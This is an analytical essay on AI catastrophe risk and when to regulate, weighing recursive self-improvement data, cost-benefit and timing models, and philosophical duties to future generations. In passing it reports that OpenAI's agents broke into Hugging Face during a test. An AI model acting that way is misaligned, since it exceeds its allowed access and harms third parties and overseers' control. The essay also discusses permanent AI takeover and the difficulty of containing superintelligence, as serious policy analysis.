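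Biological attacks are harder to carry out than cyberattacks, but defending against them is slower. Someone who wants to spread a disease still has to make the pathogen, and AI advice does not remove every physical obstacle. Weapons engineers in Yemen met a similar problem when they used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. They test-fired one, and Anthropic believes the test failed.

Vaccines cannot be distributed to a whole population as quickly as a software patch. Scientists published the genome of the coronavirus in January 2020, regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines about eleven months later, and many countries waited longer for doses. Faster vaccine design would not remove the wait for trials, manufacturing and delivery. Meanwhile, cases that double every five days grow about a millionfold in 100 days if nothing slows them. Deaths are also irreversible,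 unlike the loss of a hospital's files, which can often be restored from a backup.

AI developers have reason to restrict help with biology more tightly than help with hacking. Millions of programmers need to find flaws in their own software, so withholding a model's hacking skills also weakens defenders. Far fewer people have a legitimate need to make a virus more dangerous, and a developer can check who they are. Tight restrictions on biology still slow some vaccine research, and they don't affect models that people can download and run without safeguards.

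### From serious harm to existential harm

Even the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, was not an existential catastrophe. To end humanity, a disease would have to reach isolated communities, get past every quarantine and leave too few survivors to rebuild. A novel weapon is more likely to do this than a known one, so CB-2 is the more relevant threshold. But crossing it would show only that a model could replace certain experts. Neither the trial nor Anthropic's tests show whether anyone, with any amount of expert help, could make a disease that kills nearly everyone.

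Someone would also have to want that outcome. The hackers and weapons engineers Anthropic describes were after money, secrets or military advantage, and such a disease would probably kill them too. A few groups have cared less about survival, such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected an apocalypse. It tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s, then killed people with nerve gas in Tokyo. Its failure despite having money and trained scientists suggests that a lack of expertise was part of the problem.

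A cyberattack that shut down power and water for weeks could kill very many people, but the survivors could repair the systems. The harm would be existential only if the attack led to something worse, such as a nuclear war that ended civilisation or a group seizing power permanently. Those outcomes are possible, but the thefts and espionage of 2026 are not evidence for them.

The case for precautions does not depend on any of these further steps. A 1% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills fifty million people means an average of 500,000 deaths, which would justify extensive screening, testing and vaccine research. Only the stronger claim, that misuse could deprive later generations of any future, requires evidence that the harm would be permanent.

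## Whether action can wait

METR judged in October that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, mainly because their abilities were limited. Governments can rely on those limits only while models improve slowly enough for people to notice a new danger and respond. So whether action can wait depends largely on how fast models improve, and the biggest unknown is how much AI will help to build its successors.

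### How AI could speed up its own progress

A company can make its models more capable by using more computing power or by finding algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. In recursive self-improvement, a better model helps find better algorithms, which the company uses to build the next model.

Such a loop does not have to run away. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no people and no chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

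(return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

If the product exceeds 1, each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next. If it is below 1, AI still helps with research, but progress slows again unless the company keeps adding people or chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady. On this model, a machine able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

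### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked, but before June they had worked less in total than the humans. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI was counting running time, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery.

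The agents still needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. OpenAI measured success only on tasks where it could establish the outcome, so the figure is weak evidence about vaguer work, where agents probably need more help. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

Anthropic had published similar figures a few months earlier in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though they say this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the company's best model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

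On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without needing corrections in 76% of sessions in May, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions, though, and the results are hard to compare with OpenAI's figure because the two companies sorted tasks differently and counted different things.

Anthropic also tested research judgment, which may be the last part of the job that people keep. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This sample favored the models because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

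In one safety experiment, AI agents worked on the problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing power. If results like this were common, safety research might keep up without a slowdown. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

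### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, Anthropic would have had to get at least 15% more research done just by switching models.

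The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is about 9% per point. The true figure may be much lower. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a doubling would be a gain of only about 4% per point.

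This is mildly reassuring, but the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but the economists also cite an estimate of ten times. Using that figure in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The economists also expect the gain per point to keep rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

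AI research can speed up a great deal without reaching that point. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but this does not imply that the pace will double again. Clark told Axios in May that there was a better than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even if that happens, progress could run into other limits soon afterwards.

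### What could slow it down

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Agents need chips to run on, and they need many more to test their ideas. In 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A company whose agents produce ten times as many ideas makes much less than ten times the progress if it can run only the same number of tests.

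Nobody knows how much a shortage of chips would limit AI progress. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares two models of the industry. In the first, extra research labour can largely make up for the shortage. The second accounts for experiments having to grow as the best AI models grow, and in it extra labour can hardly make up for the shortage at all. The available data do not show which is right.

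Experiments also take time. A three-week training run still takes three weeks, even if an agent designed it in an hour. Amdahl's law describes how this limits the overall speedup. If AI does 80% of the work of research ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times faster. No further improvement in the first 80% could make it more than five times faster. Anthropic has already had a version of this problem, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

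But the slow 20% can shrink. If AI took over three quarters of it at the same tenfold speed, research would be almost seven times faster. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore has separate terms for AI that does more research per chip and AI that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. Measurements of running time, such as OpenAI's, mostly reflect the amount of work done. A fall in the number of human interventions would be a better sign that the slow part is shrinking.

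The third limit on the pace of progress is that agents do best when a computer can grade the result. They may quickly improve a program that wastes half of a chip's capacity, but this can at most double the program's speed. Finding a new way for models to learn is much harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI will probably advance in spurts and accelerate in software and mathematics before it does in messier fields.

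Even an acceleration limited to easily graded work could increase some of the main dangers well before it delivered cures. Hacking is easy to grade, since an agent either gets into a system or does not, and so are many tasks in AI research. Medicine is hard to grade because patients respond slowly to treatment.

### The case for acting before proof

The first argument for acting early is that a society that delays a technology can still adopt it later, but some of the harm from adopting it too soon may be permanent. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delay can be the best policy for a technology with large benefits and large, partly irreversible harms. This is a reason to wait before building such a technology, rather than before regulating it.

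Laws also take a long time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with many of its duties set to apply later. Anthropic points out that countries needed decades to build the inspection systems and the trust behind arms control treaties. If AI progress doubles in speed while lawmaking does not, AI will advance as much in the three years it takes to pass a law as it used to in six. Safety research has the same problem, except to the extent that AI speeds it up too.

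Changing course also gets harder over time. A company that has bought chips, hired staff and promised investors a return will look for other ways to use what it has. OpenAI saw this on a small scale in August, when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total hardly changed. A limit on one model or one kind of work may mostly shift effort to another, and more can shift as companies acquire more spare computing power.

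These arguments make a good case for setting up inspections and reporting rules now, since those take years to prepare and do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. They make a weaker case for a specific limit on training, which could be expensive from the first day and might restrict the wrong thing.

### The case for waiting

People who want to wait can reply that they will know more later. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that safety experiments can inform the decision whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how research findings could affect policy, using a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each company may take in a month, for example at 1%. Suppose a regulator also promised that no delay would outlast a fixed deadline.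 It could keep to both the cap and the deadline only if safety research advanced fast enough to bring the risk under the cap in time. The regulator therefore has to know how slow that research might be, and better evidence would let it protect the public while giving up less.

The details of such a cap also need thought, because a company that stayed exactly at 1% a month would run a risk of about 11% over a year.

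Early rules can easily miss their target. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another one when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, causing a sudden burst of AI progress when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

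These dangers are real, but several would be worse if governments waited. A legislature that acts in the weeks after a disaster has little time to get the details right, and frightened voters may well prefer the permanent ban that Bostrom fears. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, objects instead that the United States cannot pause because China would not. His objection depends on whether countries could verify an agreement.

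The last reason to wait is that restrictions take away some of AI's benefits whether or not the danger is real. If a government slows AI down and the models would have been safe anyway, people lose those benefits without becoming any safer.

### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and has a 10% chance of happening. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 10 units. If acting now uses up 2 units and halves the chance, the total expected loss falls to 7 units, with 2 from the action and 5 from the remaining risk.

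The alternative is to wait for a warning. If there is no danger, no warning comes and waiting costs nothing. If a catastrophe is on its way, there is some chance, q, that people get a warning in time to take the same action, which again costs 2 and halves the chance of disaster. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.1 × [q × (2 + 50) + (1 − q) × 100] = 10 − 4.8q

This is below 7 only if q is above 62.5%, so anyone who uses these numbers to recommend waiting has to believe that the chance of a timely warning is at least that high. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

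| Assumption changed | Cost of acting now | Waiting is better if the chance of a timely warning is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 62.5% |
| Acting costs 4, early or late | 9 | 22% |
| The chance of catastrophe is 5% | 4.5 | 21% |
| Late action removes only a quarter of the danger | 7 | No chance is high enough |

The last row matters most for AI. If late action is half as effective as early action, waiting costs 7.7 even when a warning is certain, so acting now is better. Late action could easily be less effective, because by then models would be more capable, companies would have more to lose and researchers would have had less time. But if the chance of catastrophe were below 4%, acting now would cost more than it saved.

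A warning also has to reach someone who understands it. OpenAI's staff missed several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, which makes it hard to be confident in a figure above 62.5%. But warnings are of some use, since the incident led OpenAI to pause some training.

People can also spend money to make a timely warning more likely. Suppose the chance of one is 40%, which gives waiting an expected loss of about 8.1 units. If spending half a unit on inspectors and incident reports raised that chance to 80%, the expected loss would fall to about 6.7, including the extra spending, and waiting would be slightly better than acting at once. The July letter from AI companies' employees asked for similar preparation. Such preparation helps only if governments are willing to respond when the warning comes.

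### Does precaution settle the matter?

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting without proof. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which bars them from using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof that AI is dangerous before doing anything. It is less helpful for deciding how much to do, because which measures are cost-effective still depends on the probabilities and costs in the worked example.

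A stricter version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. Häggström relies on something like it when he says developers should show that the danger is small before they release a model. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict versions of the principle forbid everything, because doing nothing is risky too. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and if superintelligence could save many of them, delaying it would also threaten serious and irreversible harm. The strict rule would then forbid a government both to allow the technology and to delay it.

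Deaths from disease are certain, but AI's power to prevent them is as unproven as its power to kill everyone. Someone who demands proof of the danger should therefore demand proof of the cures as well. Still, neither possibility can be ruled out, so delaying AI could let people die whom it would have saved, and building it could kill everyone.

Supporters could instead tell governments to compare the worst outcome of each choice and avoid the worse of the two. Haste could kill everyone alive at once, whereas delay would mean more years of ordinary illness and death. This version does favour delay, but Bostrom would dispute the comparison, since a world without advanced AI remains exposed to engineered pandemics and war, which AI might help to prevent. The rule also ignores how likely each outcome is, so taken literally it would block a cure for cancer over a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster.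 To avoid that, a government has to set a minimum probability, and then it needs to know whether estimates like Hubinger's 10% are roughly accurate.

### Growth against survival

Economists have tried to calculate how much danger the benefits could justify. In Jones's simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, while each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Using AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as

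(value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) < (growth rate ÷ yearly risk)

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. They should stop when the two sides are equal.

When people should stop using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, an assumption economists call log utility, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If they are somewhat more averse to risk, so that wellbeing has an upper limit however rich they become, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. Both results assume that using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If the yearly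 risk is 2%, people should never start, under either assumption about wellbeing.

Jones chose the risks for illustration, and his model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for supplying one. Even a government that knew exactly how much its citizens valued money would need to know whether the danger was 1% or 2% a year, and no test can distinguish the two. Other models support more caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), even if AI raised growth to 30% a year, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would accept a single, immediate risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%. In later work cited in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones concluded that it was worth spending at least 1% of national income each year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. For the United States, 1% would be roughly $310 billion a year.

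Jones found one major exception, which is that large gains in health could justify large risks. If AI made people live much longer, its benefits would no longer lose value as people grew richer, and both the gains from AI and the losses from extinction would be years of life.

### What delay costs people who are alive now

Bostrom's paper is about that exception. He considers only people who already exist and asks what would give them the longest and best lives. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with serious heart disease, and thinks the comparison with Russian roulette is wrong. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

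In the simplest version, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

That number depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. Life expectancy is also an odd guide to such a gamble, because at a 96% risk it would rise even though everybody would almost certainly die. Bostrom accepts that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and when he allows for this, the best launch date moves later.

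His next version lets safety improve with time, which makes it much more relevant to pacing. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of disaster if people launched today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately. If the risk is 10% and safety work halves it every year, the best delay is about 19 months. If safety work reduces it by only a tenth each year, people should not wait at all, because the first year of waiting would cut the risk by one percentage point while 2.5% of people died of other causes.

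But a 2.5% annual death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people with 40 years left have the same one-in-40 chance of dying every year. In fact, most people die old, and 170,000 deaths a day is about one person in 130 each year. Using that rate in the formula makes the best delay in the second case between four and five years instead of none. So a 10% risk could justify a longer slowdown than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, even on a view that ignores future generations.

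When a delay happens matters as well as how long it lasts. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before putting it to wide use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is the strongest argument against slowing down now, because it implies that a year of delay would be worth more once the system exists. However, the argument assumes that developers could contain the system while they studied it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any launch, and a superintelligent system would be much harder to contain. The argument also assumes that a developer would still have the time and the will to pause when it was closest to the rewards of launching.

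People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch of advanced AI and the least time to wait for a safer one, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay. But people's views may not follow this pattern. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent, partly because he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

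Bostrom says his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. One commenter on LessWrong expected people to use it to defend acceleration anyway, though it works by "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". A defender replied that the paper examines one part of a complicated moral question, and that others can add the rest. The largest part it leaves out is the interests of people not yet born, who would never live if humanity died out and would not be harmed by a ten-year delay in curing our diseases.

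## What the living owe to future generations

The argument for acting now concludes that failing to act would wrong future generations as well as the living. On this view, present people have a duty to future generations to reduce the risk from advanced AI where they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice, and doing nothing breaches that duty. This is a stronger claim than that a catastrophe would be bad. An earthquake is bad for the people it kills, but nobody has wronged them unless someone failed in a duty to protect them.

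The charge is also easier to make against a reckless developer than against a slow legislature, because the developer creates a risk by training a dangerous model, while the legislature only allows it. Most people think the duty not to endanger others is stricter than the duty to protect them from someone else.

AI could harm the future in two ways. It could leave later people with worse lives, for example under AI systems they cannot remove, and those people could complain about it. Or it could cause extinction, leaving no later people to complain. Some of the best arguments for a duty to the future, and some of the best objections, apply to only one of these harms.

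### People whose lives would be worse

Some philosophers argue that future people cannot have rights against anyone alive today, because people who do not exist cannot have anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* answers that they will have rights once they exist, and that present actions can violate those rights. Suppose someone hides a bomb under a school with a timer set for a hundred years. The bomber cannot know which children it will kill, and none of them has been born, but the bomber's act will still violate their rights.

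The will theory of rights doesn't allow this. It holds that having a right means being able to insist on another person's duty or to waive it, and nobody born in 2150 will be able to do that with the duties of people who died in 2100. Under the interest theory, a right protects an important interest, whether or not its holder can enforce it. This theory fits the bomb case better and also explains how a baby can have rights.

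The American philosopher John Rawls based duties to later generations on fairness. He asked what people would agree to if they did not know which generation they belonged to. They would not want their ancestors to have saved nothing, but they would also not want to go hungry for their descendants. Rawls thought they would choose the rate of saving that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Under this "just savings principle", each generation must save enough for its successors to establish and keep just institutions. Once those institutions are secure, justice does not require people to keep making their descendants richer.

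Permanently handing power to AI systems, or to a small group that controls them, would clearly violate Rawls's principle, because later generations could then never have just institutions. Liberals can object to such a future on similar grounds. Schmidt argues in *The freedom of future people* that the usual reasons for valuing freedom are also reasons to care how free people will be in the long term. Rawls is less helpful on extinction, since he mostly assumed that the number of future people was fixed. His principle also does not settle how much risk a generation may take with its institutions in return for something like a cure for cancer.

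The duty to give later people better lives also faces the non-identity problem, a puzzle that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Everyone grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child. Large policies affect who meets whom and when people have children. The European Commission has found that Erasmus, a programme that sends students abroad, may have led to more than a million births. Changing the course of AI would probably affect far more couples than Erasmus has.

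Suppose governments let companies race to build advanced AI, and the people of 2200 live under AI systems they cannot remove. If governments had slowed the race, different people would have been born instead. On the usual understanding, a choice harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the people of 2200 have lives worth living, the race did not leave any of them worse off, so it seems to have harmed none of them, even though it made the world of 2200 much worse.

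One reply is to define harm differently. On the threshold view, a choice harms people if it brings them into existence below a standard to which everyone has a claim, even if they could never have had a better life. Whether AI systems that kept everyone fed, healthy and powerless would harm people then depends on the standard. They might harm nobody if the standard is having one's basic needs met, but they would harm everyone if it is living under just institutions. On its own, the threshold view implies that stealing a rich man's car does not harm him, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests counting an act as harmful if it meets either definition.

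Parfit thought that the identity of future people makes no difference to what we should do. He imagined two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. The first tests pregnant women and treats their unborn children for a condition that would disable them. The second tests women before they conceive. Those with the condition take a harmless treatment and wait at least two months before conceiving, so they have a different, healthy child. Each programme prevents the same number of disabilities. Only cancelling the first would make particular children worse off, but Parfit considered the programmes equally worthwhile.

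If he is right, the non-identity problem does not excuse anyone for leaving the people of 2200 in a terrible world. It may only change how we describe the wrong, from wronging future generations to acting wrongly because of how those generations would live. A government deciding what to do about AI has little reason to care about that difference. The problem also matters less if the danger is close. A child born in 2026 will turn 74 in 2100, and no policy can now change who that child is.

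### Whether extinction wrongs anyone but the living

In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes that many philosophers assume extinction would be bad or wrong and move straight to preventing it. She has argued that extinction wrongs only the people alive when it happens. She starts from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People who never exist cannot reject anything, and they do not miss the lives they might have had. The loss of civilisation is not a sufficient objection either, because no particular person could make that complaint. The remaining objections are the pain and early death of existing people and their distress at knowing that humanity will end.

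This matches what most people believe about having children. Parents should not knowingly have a child whose life would be miserable, but a couple wrongs nobody by deciding not to have a child who would be happy. If every couple freely made that choice, humanity would die out, and it is hard to say whom they would have wronged.

On this view, reckless AI development is still wrong, because a system that killed everyone would wrong eight billion people. But the developers would not also have wronged the trillions of people who would then never be born. Critics reply that nothing in contractualism itself prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. If they have one, though, it is hard to explain why the childless couple has done nothing wrong.

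It may be better to look for a duty to keep humanity going that is not owed to possible people. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed one in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). He thought that earlier ethics had dealt only with people who shared the same present, because the effects of human action did not reach much further. Modern technology could alter or end the conditions of human life, so he thought ethics needed a new rule, which he worded in several ways. One version was "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Another required protecting "genuine human life", which suggests that keeping people alive as the pets of an AI system would not be enough.

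Jonas thought humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness, because without people there would be no morality at all. He admitted that willing the end of humanity involves no logical contradiction, and that only metaphysics could ultimately justify the duty to continue. Near the end of the 1972 essay he wrote "here is where I get stuck", because he thought modern science had eroded the foundations for any such norm. The essay may not persuade someone who does not already feel that humanity ought to continue. Jonas tried to supply the missing foundations in a later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

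Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, began instead with what living people already care about. *The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012) popularized two scenarios in which you live out your natural life, but either the Earth is destroyed 30 days after your death or nobody can have children any more. He thought that many activities would then lose much of their point. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists medical research, political reform and protecting the environment among them, and possibly even art and the pleasures of food. If he is right, the value of our lives depends on people living after us.

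In his 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler gave four kinds of reason for caring about future generations. We have an interest in their survival because our projects depend on it. We love humanity, and we value things that would vanish with it, such as friendship and singing. We also stand in a kind of reciprocal relationship with later generations, since they depend on us for their existence and the value of our lives depends on them. Meijers and Wolters point out in their review that Scheffler does not put the matter primarily in moral terms. His argument therefore supports preventing extinction more directly than it supports the claim that failing to prevent it wrongs someone.

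Another reviewer, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on how future people improve our own lives when quadrillions of their lives may be at stake. Scheffler denies that he meant this, and says we have an interest in their survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that, in that case, his reason adds little to the ordinary view that future people matter.

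Scheffler's argument also works best for an extinction that people see coming. If AI killed everyone within a week, there would be no time for people's work to lose its point. The encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Catriona McKinnon that avoids this problem. She suggests that creating or speeding up something that could cause extinction undermines people's security even if extinction never happens. If she is right, developers could wrong people simply by exposing them to the risk.

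### Counting the people who might live

The best-known argument for a duty to the far future is that it could contain an enormous number of people. Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. But *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) cites a survey in which only 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

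Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have built on Parfit's comparison. Bostrom counts any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, with AI the largest source of risk at one in ten. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

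Their conclusion depends on how many future people they expect. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives a simple version of the estimate. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. A much smaller number would still outweigh the living. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion, so 800 billion future people would be eight times as many.

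Suppose a policy reduces the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%.

| People counted | Average number of lives saved |
|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 8 million |
| 800 billion future people | A further 800 million |
| 100 trillion future people | A further 100 billion |

The 8 million are people who would otherwise have died, while the people in the other rows would otherwise never have lived. Anyone who agrees with Finneron-Burns would leave those rows out. But someone who is unsure could count each future life as 1% of a living person's, and 800 billion future people would still double the policy's value.

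Longtermists can make their case without claiming that adding happy people makes the world better. Southan (2022) explains that Greaves and MacAskill also argue from ways to improve the lives of a large future population whose size stays about the same. Preventing a permanent AI takeover that left people alive would be one such improvement. If 800 billion people will live either way, reducing the chance of such a takeover by 0.1 percentage points would spare 800 million of them from it on average. The risk of takeover therefore supports a duty to future generations on broader grounds than the risk of extinction does.

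### Does a later life count for less?

Economists usually discount future benefits, so that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. American agencies use rates of 2% to 7% a year. At 3%, a single death today would count for more than two million deaths in 500 years, so the calculation would give almost no weight to people in the far future.

Discounting future money makes sense because money can earn interest and because an extra dollar will matter less to people if they become richer. Neither reason implies that a death matters less because it happens later, and the bomb under the school would be just as wrong if its timer ran for two hundred years. The assumption that later deaths matter less is pure time preference, which Rawls, Parfit and the economist Frank Ramsey all rejected. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) likewise say in *The moral case for long-term thinking* that the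 moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

People sometimes defend discounting because the alternative looks too demanding. If there will be trillions of future people and each counts fully, the living might have to give up almost everything for small improvements in later lives. This worry is reasonable, but a limit on how much anyone must sacrifice would address it more directly. We do not have to give all our money to strangers abroad, even though their lives are worth as much as ours.

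It does make sense to discount future people's welfare for the chance that they will never exist. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, while another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Humanity would have about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years at Stern's rate, but a 37% chance at a tenth of it. Someone who found the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%, rather than the rates themselves, which would give 0.4%. The far future therefore keeps much of its weight unless one is very confident that the risk is high.

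### Why a more dangerous future is worth less

People who think the risk of extinction is high usually also think it very valuable to reduce that risk. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that these views fit together badly. In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the risk of extinction is the same, r, in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

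v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose people now remove a fraction f of this century's risk without changing the risk in later ones. Their chance of survival rises by fr. If they survive, they gain this century and the same expected future as before, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is

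fr × v/r = fv

In this model, the value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also makes it more likely that something else will destroy humanity soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly.

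The number of future people in the earlier example therefore depends on the risk. At ten billion people a century, 800 billion people would fill 80 centuries, and in Thorstad's model humanity can expect that many only if the risk is about 1.2% a century. At 20% a century, it can expect only 40 billion people after this century. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would then save 40 million future people on average, not 800 million. The model thus greatly weakens the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. Future generations would still have much more at stake than the living, because 40 million is five times the 8 million living people the cut would save.

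Longtermists usually reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", having acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and will be much safer once it has learned. Thorstad shows that this reply works if the dangerous period is short. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the gain falls to 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, to about a tenth of a century. The gain shrinks because humanity, even if it survived this century, would probably be destroyed in a later one.

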